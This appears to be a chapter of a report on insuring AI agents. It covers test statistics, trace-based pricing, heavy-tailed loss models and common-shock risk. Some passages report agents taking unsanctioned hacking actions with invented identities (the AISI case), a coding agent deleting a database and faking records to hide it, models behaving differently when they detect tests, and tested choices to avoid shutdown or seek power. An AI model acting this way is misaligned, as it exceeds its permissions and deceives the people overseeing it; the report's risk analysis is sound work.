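Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below applies it to an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day.

| Clean test tasks | Upper bound on failures per task | Failures per year at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 365 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 36.5 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.65 |
| 55 million | 1 in 18 million | 0.02 |

An agent could therefore pass 300,000 tasks without an error and still fail 3.65 times a year on average. This figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. A single failure in n tasks would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

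To support the portfolio's assumed failure rate of 2 per cent a year, a tester would need 55 million tasks without a failure, or 150 years of one firm's work. The amount of testing is the same in any unit, because 3 ÷ 0.02 is 150 firm-years. Tests of a practical size can therefore identify an agent that fails often, but they can't show that an agent's failure rate is as low as 2 per cent a year. A thousand insured firms accumulate 150 firm-years in about eight weeks, which is a strong argument for pooling records of real use.

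This bound also depends on the trials being independent. If a tester runs the same 300 tasks 1,000 times each, and the agent nearly always handles a given task in the same way, the test gives little more information than 300 trials. The upper bound is then close to 1 in 100, not the 1 in 100,000 that 300,000 independent trials would give.

### From an agent's log to a claim

A pass-or-fail count ignores most of what happens in a test. An agent that finishes a task after overwriting a live database without a backup gets the same mark as one that took no risks. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose pricing from the trace, the log of an agent's actions during a task. Their four-step method, trace-economic underwriting, treats one customer, one task and one trace together as the unit of exposure.

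1. A program sorts each logged action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. Fixed rules score each action for how widely it could do damage, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task and how clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent. The program multiplies the weighted total by a score for irreversibility, which is 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion.
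3. A risk score R for the whole trace combines the average action score, with a weight of 60 per cent, and the average of the highest action scores, with a weight of 40 per cent. One dangerous action can therefore dominate a long and otherwise harmless log. A formula then converts R into a probability of failure.
4. The program estimates the size of the loss from the customer's assets and the type of task, applies the policy's deductible and limit, and reduces the result if the log would leave the cause in doubt. Multiplying by the probability of failure gives the expected claim.

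In a worked example, an agent has to repair some date-handling code and then update a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing and score zero. The code edit scores 0.081 and the database update, which the agent runs without a rehearsal, scores 0.621. The risk score for the trace is 0.29. With the default settings, the probability of failure is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(6R − 3)) = 22 per cent.

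With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss before policy terms is about $6,450.

This probability depends on the formula's settings and is not a measured frequency. With the same settings, the formula's constant alone gives a log containing only file reads a 4.7 per cent probability of failure. Xu and colleagues accept that each field of work needs its own settings, which an insurer would fit to traces with known outcomes. The relationship between risky actions and failure can even reverse. Coding agents tend to fail after risky actions, but some customer-service agents fail because a company rule stops them from acting at all.

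#### How well the prices fit

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 tasks across four types of customer. When every customer paid the same price, the average gap between price and expected loss was $17,700 per task. Pricing from traces reduced the gap to $569. However, both the expected losses and the traces came from a simulator, which drew a hidden probability of failure for each task and then generated actions from that probability with some noise added. The small error therefore shows that the method can recover a risk built into the data.

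Failed runs are much harder to tell from successful ones in real traces. On 5,000 logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 68 per cent. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a customer or claims adjuster can check how it was calculated. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an insurer, but neither method is accurate enough to support a precise price.

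They also used 1,000 real coding traces to simulate a safety rule under which someone reviews a task whenever the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of the review. Reviewing 19 per cent of tasks cut expected shortfall in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent, to about $3,100. Accurate prices without reviews left the shortfall unchanged, because a price doesn't prevent a loss. No reviewer stopped an agent. The calculation multiplies each expected loss by an assumed effect of review, so the 72 per cent depends on that assumption and on the invented dollar values.

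The team checked the labels by giving an expert 300 traces with the answers already filled in. The expert left 295 unchanged, although a person who starts from a completed form may be inclined to agree with it. The reviewers rated the reasoning behind the loss figure as fully sound for only 53.7 per cent of traces and partially sound for the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses, which they calibrated on public incidents because no insurer's closed claims were available. They present the results as evidence about which pricing policies work better, not as rates for an insurer to charge.

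#### Whether only bounded roles can be priced

Xu and colleagues go on to claim that insurers can price an agent in this way only if it works in a defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. They support this with a theorem. For claims of a given maximum size, the number of past episodes that guarantees an improvement over a flat price grows roughly in line with

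d ÷ Δ²,

where d is the number of features needed to describe a trace and Δ is the reduction in squared pricing error that perfect use of the trace would bring. A defined role caps d, because it limits both the kinds of action and the length of the task. A general-purpose agent has no such cap, so no finite number of episodes is guaranteed to be enough.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of episodes but doesn't prove that pricing fails with fewer. Xu and colleagues concede that prediction isn't impossible in principle and that software could compress a general agent's traces into a manageable set of features. Their better argument is about contracts. If nobody has specified what an agent may do, a claims adjuster can't check why the insurer chose its price category, and the customer can't tell which activities the premium covers. The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent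 and come from an unchanging source. A defined role makes these assumptions more plausible, but the provider can still replace the model.

### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

If 1,000 test questions produce no dangerous answer, the rule of three can only put the rate below about 1 in 330. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from such a test. The same question can produce different answers on different attempts, so they estimate each question's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of questions grows.

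Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions come to resemble one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel form, for a transformed version of each elicitation probability p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

If the assumption holds, the value of ψ that only one question in n exceeds rises linearly with ln n. The forecast comes from fitting this line to the ten highest values in the test and extending it to the number of questions expected in real use.

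Suppose, as an invented example, that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. As the number of questions grows tenfold, the exponent of ten shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in ψ means that the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 questions is therefore about 1 in 460, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is about 1 in 60. An agent that looked safe in the test could therefore fail regularly on a few inputs.

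Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also ran a test closer to agent failures, with 100,000 sets of standing instructions that a company might give a model. They used multiple-choice questions to measure whether each set led the model to choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. When a small sample contained no such choice, their forecasts of how often the model would make one were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of more than 12,000.

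An insurer would care most about the chance of at least one failure across all questions. For the chemical and biological requests, the forecasts of that chance from 1,000 test questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average. An error of this size could turn an expected loss of $10,000 into an estimate of $500 or $200,000, so the forecasts are far too rough for setting a premium, though accurate enough to warn a developer.

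The method also has requirements that insurers may not be able to meet. The test questions must come from the same distribution as the real ones, and the test must be large enough for its ten highest values to reflect the true tail. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. They expect the method to extend to billions of questions, but nobody has verified this. Their experiments used single answers from models released in 2024, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps can fail through a combination of actions that no single answer would reveal.

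### Why customers' failure rates differ from test rates

A test measures one version of an agent, which may be replaced before a yearly policy ends. If a firm's estimated failure rate of 2 per cent a year is correct in January, but an update in July makes failures ten times as frequent, its expected number of failures for the year rises from 0.02 to 0.11. Trout and colleagues therefore want testers to repeat their work regularly, and note that some standards already require quarterly technical evaluations. Frequent testing makes each estimate less precise, though, because the count of clean tasks restarts at zero with each new version.

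An agent's overall failure rate also depends on the mix of work a firm gives it. Suppose a test is 99 per cent look-ups, which fail once in a million tasks, and 1 per cent payments, which fail once in 1,000. The overall rate is about 1 in 91,000. If the firm later uses the agent for payments 20 per cent of the time, the rate rises to about 1 in 5,000, or 18 times as high, even though the agent is no worse at either task. An insurer therefore needs a separate rate for each kind of work, and each rate requires its own large test.

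A fixed failure rate does not apply when attackers choose the inputs. If one malicious input in 100,000 defeats an agent, a customer sending ordinary requests might never find it, but an attacker who automates 100,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of success and can then reuse or sell the input. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts do not account for real adversaries adapting to a model. Even tests with hostile prompts can stop too early. Trout and colleagues report that a model's refusals often hold on the first prompt but weaken by the tenth.

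Finally, an agent may behave differently when its model recognises a test. Suppose an agent detects 90 per cent of tests and avoids failures whenever it does. Then only 30,000 of 300,000 clean tasks are evidence of how it behaves in real work, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. More testing does not fix this unless the tests become harder to distinguish from real work. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because a model that treats a hacking exercise as a game may attack targets it would have left alone if it had thought they were real.

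### Ten runs out of 122

A test's failure rate can be hard to interpret even when the failures are real, as a UK case shows. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing agents' hacking skills in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

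Ten runs out of 122 is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.5 to 14 per cent. The rate differed greatly between models. Nine of the ten runs were of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
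| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Below about 7%, by the rule of three |

All these intervals are calculated as if the runs were independent, but some were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Because some of the 122 runs were linked, they provide less information than 122 independent runs would, and the intervals in the table are too narrow.

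The test conditions also differed from those of an ordinary customer. To see the most that the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that they could not solve the challenge within its permitted scope, although some agents broke the limits even with correct instructions. AISI reports mixed evidence on whether the agents thought the exercise was fictional, so it is also unclear whether any recognition of the test biased the results upward or downward.

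The 8 per cent rate can't be applied to routine business tasks, because each run was a long and difficult hacking challenge. For an illustrative firm with 1,000 tasks a day, it would imply about 80 such incidents daily, which is absurd. AISI also sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. But an insurer can't assume that the rate among its customers is negligible, because some firms give agents passwords and payment rights that the tested agents didn't have. The report is useful for underwriting because it documents a way for agents to fail and suggests questions about internet access, filters and monitoring.

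An insurer that uses test results must decide how much weight to give them relative to its own claims. One standard approach counts the tests as a certain amount of past experience. Suppose tests suggest a failure rate of 2 per cent, and the illustrative insurer then sees 30 claims from its 1,000 firms in the first year. If it counts the tests as 500 firm-years of experience, it adds 10 imaginary failures to the 30 real ones and divides by 1,500, which gives a failure rate of 2.7 per cent and an expected loss of $13.3m. If it counts them as 5,000 firm-years, the expected loss is $10.8m, and if only 50, it is $14.8m. The $4m difference between the highest and lowest estimates comes entirely from the weight given to the tests, and the insurer has little evidence for choosing that weight because agents change every few months.

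## Estimating how large the largest losses can be

So far every failure in the illustrative portfolio has cost $500,000. Real losses would range from trivial to large enough to ruin a company, so an insurer also has to estimate severity, the distribution of loss sizes. Banks have worked on a closely related problem, which they call operational risk, since the early 2000s. It covers losses from failed processes, people and systems and from external events, so it would include most of the damage an agent could do inside a bank. The banks' methods can be applied to agents fairly easily, but they have the same weaknesses there that led regulators to stop relying on the results.

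### Simulating a year of losses

Banks and insurers usually model the number of losses separately from the size of each one. They often model the number with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate, and they fit a distribution of sizes to past losses. A computer then simulates a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each, applying the deductible and limit, and adding up the payments. If it simulates 100,000 years, the value at risk at 0.5 per cent is the annual total that only 500 of those years exceed.

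A simulation's information about large losses comes entirely from the severity distribution, so simulating more years adds none. A distribution chosen for convenience can be badly wrong. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which models the risk that attackers exploit software flaws, uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It sets the curve from two published figures for each industry, the median loss and the loss that one incident in 20 exceeds. Two points in the ordinary range provide very little information about an incident a thousand times larger, and the paper warns that this approach understates the extreme tail.

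### Fitting only the largest losses

The usual remedy is to fit a separate distribution to the losses above a high threshold. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) applies this approach to cyber losses. It relies on a result from extreme value theory, which Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, set out for bank losses. For nearly all common distributions, losses X above a high enough threshold u approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

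P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u) ÷ β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale, and ξ determines how slowly the probability falls as losses grow. The approximation holds only above the threshold. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary losses that follow a different pattern, while one that is too high leaves too few losses to fit. A common rule of thumb is to use the largest 5 per cent, so an insurer with 1,000 agent claims would estimate the tail from 50 of them.

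The simplest member of the family is the Pareto distribution. For losses above a minimum θ,

P(X > x) = (θ ÷ x)^α.

The tail exponent α equals 1/ξ, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is 32 times rarer if α is 1.5, but only eight times rarer if α is 0.9.

When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. With a minimum loss of $1m and an α of 0.9, for example, the layer of each loss from $1m to $10m adds $2.6m to the average, the layer from $10m to $100m adds $3.3m, and the layer from $100m to $1bn adds $4.1m. Each layer adds 26 per cent more than the one below it, so the sum grows without limit. If α is 1.1, each layer adds 21 per cent less than the one below it, and the average is $11m.

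An infinite mean is a property of the model, since actual losses are finite. In practice, it means that the average of past losses never stabilizes, because the next very large claim can raise it sharply however many claims the insurer has already collected.

### One set of claims, three possible tails

Suppose two of the illustrative portfolio's 20 failures a year each cause at least $1m of damage, and these large losses follow a Pareto distribution. The table shows what an insurer would expect to pay for each large loss, depending on α.

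| α | Average large loss | Expected payment per large loss, up to $10m | Expected payment per large loss, layer from $100m to $1bn | Size that the year's largest loss exceeds once in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3m | $2.4m | $0.14m | $54m |
| 1.1 | $11m | $3.1m | $1.3m | about $230m |
| 0.9 | Infinite | $3.6m | $4.1m | about $780m |

The choice of the exponent α changes the expected payment by about half for cover up to $10m, and thirtyfold for the layer from $100m to $1bn. An insurer can therefore tolerate a poor estimate of α if it sells only low limits, but not if it covers the high layer.

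How well could the insurer estimate α? With n losses above the minimum θ, the standard estimate is

α = n ÷ Σ ln(xᵢ ÷ θ),

and its standard error is roughly α ÷ √n. If 30 losses give an estimate of 1.1, the standard error is 0.2 and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. All three rows of the table are consistent with those 30 losses. At two large losses a year, the insurer would need 15 years to collect even that many. It would need about 120, or 60 years of claims, to tell an α of 1.1 from one of 0.9.

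Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the Pareto curve holds far beyond the data. If the true α is 1.1, there is an 83 per cent chance that none of the 30 losses reaches $100m. The insurer would probably have to price the layer from $100m to $1bn without having seen a loss in it.

### What bank and cyber losses look like

Heavy tails are common in real loss data. Moscadelli's 2004 analysis of about 47,000 losses at 89 banks, which Cirillo and Taleb reuse, divided the losses into eight business lines, such as retail banking and trading. The estimated tail exponents ran from about 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1. Sampling error could explain some of the estimates below 1. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, count two exponents significantly below 1, while Cirillo and Taleb count three. But one such line is enough to give a bank's total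 loss an infinite mean, because the heaviest tail dominates the sum.

*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examined what such estimates meant for banks that used them in their capital models. (LDA stands for loss distribution approach, the banking name for modelling frequency and severity separately.) The paper described what Cirillo and Taleb call the "one loss causes ruin" problem. If the mean is infinite, so is expected shortfall, and a single loss can exceed a bank's minimum capital or even its entire market value. Value at risk remains finite but becomes extremely large at the confidence levels that regulators use.

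Embrechts's slides, *Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, contrast Moscadelli's results with a 2006 paper by Dutta and Perry, who concluded that extreme value methods failed and proposed a different family of curves. One of their tests for a good severity distribution was whether it gave "realistic capital estimates". This is a sensible check on a fitted curve, but it builds in a view of how bad losses can be, so an insurer that rejects every model with an alarming answer will never find out if its risk really is that high.

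Cyber losses seem to have even heavier tails than bank losses. Chen and Wang cite two studies that put the tail exponent between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents. They also cite evidence that cost overruns in IT projects can have exponents of 1 or less.

The newest estimate comes from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used an AI model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. The claims did not reliably show the full economic loss, so they measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available each year. The fitted curve corresponds to an α of 0.74, which means that an event with ten times as many victims is only about 5.5 times rarer.

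They then extrapolated from the MOVEit breach, the largest event in their data, in which attackers stole files from users of a popular file-transfer program. They assigned it a deliberately generous cost of $2bn.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Assumed cost | Average interval between events of at least this size | Standard deviation of the interval | Cost divided by interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2bn | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | $0.5bn a year |
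| 10 | $20bn | 28 years | 40 years | $0.7bn a year |
| 100 | $200bn | 206 years | 621 years | $1.0bn a year |
| 1,000 | $2,000bn | 906 years | 4,486 years | $2.2bn a year |

Henderson and colleagues find this encouraging, pointing out that natural disasters have cost more than $200bn twice in the last 20 years and that insurance markets survived. But the final column, which divides their assumed costs by their intervals, shows that each step up in size adds more to the average yearly cost than the last, as expected when α is below 1. The standard deviations come from refitting the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data, and for the two largest sizes they are about three to five times the averages. The true interval for a $200bn event could therefore be far shorter than 206 years.

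The shape of the curve is also uncertain. The power law passed Henderson and colleagues' statistical test, but a lognormal curve and a power law with a cut-off fitted slightly better, though not significantly. Both would make extreme events rarer. The researchers also suggest that people limit a disaster once they notice it. During the NotPetya attack, for instance, some firms switched off their computers as word spread. Agents may give people less time to react. The data also describe attacks across many organisations, so they are at best a rough guide to what one firm's agent could cost.

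### Why bank regulators dropped the models

For years, international rules let banks use models of this kind to set their own capital for operational risk. Banks had to hold enough capital to cover a loss that they would exceed only once in 1,000 years, and they had to estimate that loss from far shorter records. The choice of threshold, curve and outside data could therefore greatly change the estimate.

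In March 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed abolishing the models. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) objected mainly that the models were inherently complex and that banks built them in so many different ways that nobody could compare the results. These problems had made capital calculations more variable and eroded confidence in banks' reported capital ratios. The final rules, published in December 2017, replaced the models with a single formula based on a bank's financial statements and its past losses.

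A common formula makes banks comparable, but it doesn't measure the tail any better. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, criticised the proposed formula for instability, among other weaknesses. The Committee complained about inconsistency but did not show that heavy-tailed models were wrong about large losses. Insurers of AI agents must also choose between a common formula and their own models, with much less data. If each insurer fits its own curve to a few dozen claims, the resulting capital figures will probably reflect modelling choices more than the risk from customers' agents.

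### Knight Capital: 212 orders and $460m

A curve fitted to claims also doesn't show how a small error becomes a huge loss. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460m because of faulty trading software. The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but it acted on real systems faster than people could intervene. The account below comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

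Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a flag that had once activated the old code, so orders carrying the flag activated it again. The old code was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's request had been filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares and had not retested the rest of the code.

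When the market opened, 212 small customer orders reached the faulty server. The server didn't register when these orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5bn of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15bn of shares that it had sold without owning.

Knight had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2m limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits. While trying to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly,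 and those servers began to fail in the same way.

Knight's loss history would have given an insurer little warning. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5m when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Under the Pareto curves in the earlier example, the chance that another loss of at least $7.5m would reach $460m is about 1 in 480 if α is 1.5, 1 in 93 if it is 1.1 and 1 in 41 if it is 0.9. An underwriter would have learned more by asking what would automatically stop the order system than by trying to choose among those figures. Knight paid a $12m penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

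### What sets the maximum for an agent

Knight's loss depended on how much its software could trade, how fast it traded, how long it ran and how much it cost to undo the trades. The same quantities give a rough ceiling for an AI agent:

maximum loss = the smaller of (value within reach) and (loss per minute × minutes until someone stops it), minus whatever the firm can reverse.

In a hypothetical case, an agent that pays invoices develops a fault and sends ten wrong payments a minute, each for $5,000. If nobody notices for two hours, it could send $6m. If the account holds only $4m, the loss can't exceed $4m, and if the bank recovers $1m of that, the firm loses $3m. An alarm that stopped the agent after ten minutes would cap the loss at $500,000, even if the bank recovered nothing.

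**Permissions** determine the value within reach. Written permissions can understate it if an agent can find other credentials, as happened at PocketOS.

**Speed** matters most when an agent repeats an action, as Knight's software did. The PocketOS deletion did all its damage at once, so a faster alarm would have made no difference.

**Reversibility** determines how much of the damage remains. PocketOS would have lost far more if its cloud host had not recovered the data. Removing irreversibility from Xu and colleagues' risk score worsened its ranking of dangerous tasks more than removing either the breadth of possible damage or the uncertainty of an action.

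**Time to detection** is hard to predict when an agent's own output is the main evidence of what it did. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, then created about 4,000 fake records that covered up the loss. An insurer should therefore measure detection time with logs that the agent can't alter.

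The largest possible loss also grows as firms trust agents with more. Trout and colleagues think the most severe incidents are getting worse, from an airline chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. These individual cases don't establish a trend in severity, but they are a good reason not to treat the largest past loss as the largest possible one.

### What a policy limit changes

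An insurer can cap its own loss without knowing any of this by writing a limit into the policy. The next table shows the insurer's expected yearly payments for the illustrative portfolio, with two large losses a year and 18 failures that still cost $500,000 each.

| Limit for each loss | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| $10m | $13.7m | $15.1m | $16.2m |
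| $1bn | $14.9m | $21m | $31m |

With a $500,000 limit, the insurer expects to pay $10m whatever the exponent, because it pays the same amount for a $1m loss as for a $1bn loss. Its expected payment is finite even when the average loss is infinite. The limit therefore removes most of the modelling problem for the insurer, at least when losses happen one at a time.

The $500,000 limit does not reduce the damage itself. Losses above it fall on the firms or the people they harm, and average another $5m a year if α is 1.5 and $21m if α is 1.1. If α is 0.9, they have no finite average. A firm can pay its share only until it runs out of money, after which injured customers and strangers go uncompensated or the public pays. A loss the size of Knight's would exhaust even the $50m limits that Munich Re and AIUC offer and leave $410m uncovered.

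### Whether scenarios and engineering limits can replace data

Some of this uncertainty may be unnecessary. No firm can lose more than it owns, and engineers can often work out what a system can do. An insurer could then estimate the worst case from scenarios and physical or technical limits, without waiting decades for claims data.

Cirillo and Taleb offer a statistical version of this argument. They take a bank's total value as the upper bound H on its losses. For a loss Y above a minimum L, they define

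Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) ÷ (H − L)).

This barely changes losses far below H but stretches those near H towards infinity. They fit an ordinary heavy-tailed curve to Z and then convert the result back to Y, which makes both the average and the expected shortfall finite. In a simulated test with a true average of 5,940, a sample of 1,000 losses averaged 3,516, while their method gave 5,922.

The simulation used the correct upper bound, which an insurer wouldn't know. Cirillo and Taleb say that the exact bound matters little as long as its order of magnitude is right. When they halved it from 100 billion to 50 billion for one line of bank losses, value at risk at 1 per cent hardly changed and expected shortfall fell by 13 per cent. For agents, even the order of magnitude may be uncertain. In the Pareto example with an α of 0.9, capping losses at $1bn gives an average loss of $11m, and capping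 them at $100bn gives $23m. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can produce varying or misleading results. A bound based on a firm's own value also leaves out any harm to others that the firm cannot pay for.

Scenario analyses also produce conflicting estimates. Henderson and colleagues report that early studies of extreme cyberattacks estimated the damage at between 0.2 and 2 per cent of GDP, partly because they had no common method. A later study applied one economic model to six scenarios and estimated losses from $0.7bn to $35bn. Some of that range reflects real differences between the scenarios, but an insurer still has to decide how likely each one is.

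An engineering limit can do better, because it reduces the loss itself. If a bank refuses to let an agent's account send more than $10m, the average large loss in the example is between $2.4m and $3.6m for all three exponents. A $10m policy limit gives the insurer the same protection, but leaves someone else to bear any loss above $10m.

Such a limit can easily go unenforced, as it did at Knight. An assessor who relied on Knight's $2m account limit would have underestimated the loss by a factor of more than 200. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Even a small chance that a cap fails can greatly raise the average loss. If α is 1.1 and a $10m cap holds in 99 out of 100 large failures, but the loss reaches $1bn in the other one, the average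 large loss is about $13m instead of $3.1m.

Insurers can reasonably use an engineering limit in place of loss data if someone outside the agent's control enforces it and the insurer has seen it work in a test. A bank's transfer cap or a backup that the agent has no credentials to delete can meet that standard, but an instruction to the agent to stay within its budget can't. The approach works best for the policyholder's own money and data. It is much weaker when an agent can reach other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because the possible damage then depends on what those companies have connected and how well they have protected it.

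## Checking whether one cause can hit many policyholders at once

So far, a failure at one firm in the illustrative portfolio has left the other 999 unaffected. Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. Insurers call such a cause a common shock, and the obvious example for AI agents is a defect in a shared model.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 firms run their agents on the same model. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the provider releases a defective version. If that happens, each of the 600 firms has a 50 per cent chance of losing $500,000, so on average 300 firms lose a total of $150m. Ordinary failures continue as before.

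The expected loss rises by 1 per cent of $150m, from $10m to $11.5m. The once-in-200-years loss rises from about $16m to about $160m, because the shock comes in one year out of 100, and in about half of those years the total exceeds $160m ($150m from the defect plus the usual $10m). So a 15 per cent increase in the average loss comes with a tenfold increase in the loss the insurer must be able to survive. The insurer would probably see no warning in its own claims, because there is an 82 per cent chance that no such shock occurs in 20 years.

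### Why more policies do not help

Pooling works because independent losses partly cancel out. To see how a common shock changes this, let M be the average loss per policy in a year, N the number of policies and q the yearly chance of the shock. Let D be how much the shock raises the expected average loss. Here D is 0.6 × 0.5 × $500,000, or $150,000.

M varies for two reasons. Within any one kind of year, with or without the shock, the firms' losses are still independent, so M scatters around its expected value with a variance of s² ÷ N, where s is about $73,000. The expected value itself also jumps, from $10,000 in an ordinary year to $160,000 in a shock year. A quantity that takes two values D apart, the higher one with probability q, has a variance of q(1 − q)D². Adding the two parts gives

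Var(M) = s² ÷ N + q(1 − q)D².

More policies shrink the first term towards zero but leave the second unchanged. The standard deviation of M can therefore never fall below

√(0.01 × 0.99) × $150,000 ≈ $14,900.

Xu and colleagues derive the same limit for agent insurance and conclude that insurers need to treat failures from a common model update separately, however accurately they price each task. In the table, the assumed share of firms using the shared model is 60 per cent at every portfolio size.

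| Policies | Standard deviation per policy, no shock | The same, with the shock | Once-in-200-years loss per policy, no shock | The same, with the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $7,000 | $16,600 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| 1,000 | $2,200 | $15,100 | $16,000 | $160,000 |
| 10,000 | $700 | $14,900 | $11,900 | $160,000 |

An insurer that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 such policies faces a $1.6bn loss instead of a $160m one. New policies reduce the loss per policy only if they don't depend on the same model. If the insurer instead added 1,000 firms that never use the model to its original 1,000, the once-in-200-years loss would fall to about $85,000 per policy.

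### Where a common cause could come from

Trout and colleagues describe six sources of accumulation for AI agents.

| Source | How one cause reaches many firms | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 per cent of deployments | In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering, then withdrew the change a week later |
| Cloud hosts | Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60 per cent of the cloud services that agents run on | Cyber insurers have modelled large cloud outages for years |
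| Shared applications and tools | One bug or bad setting reaches every customer of a product | Researchers found a flaw in all agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce that could leak customer data |
| Universal vulnerabilities | One attack works on nearly every model, or on a protocol that nearly every agent uses | Demonstrations, but no major loss |
| Interacting agents | Agents at different firms react to each other and amplify an error | Experiments and small public episodes |
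| Changes in law | One ruling or statute widens the liability of many policyholders | Unforeseen legal shifts contributed to a near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s |

An insurer can trace the first three sources by asking each firm who supplies its model, hosting and software. The 80 per cent figure covers three companies, whose shares average about 27 per cent, so it is less alarming than it may look. The illustrative insurer is more concentrated, with 60 per cent of its customers on one model. A real insurer could easily reach that level if it sold most of its policies through one software platform or to one industry.

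According to Trout and colleagues, a provider's failure does less damage because providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. A backup helps most when a model goes offline and much less when it keeps running but makes bad decisions, because someone has to notice the bad decisions before switching. The same researchers warn that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong output while appearing to work normally.

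A common shock can happen without a fault. Trout and colleagues point out that many firms' risks can change at once when a provider retires a model or when a new model gives agents new abilities.

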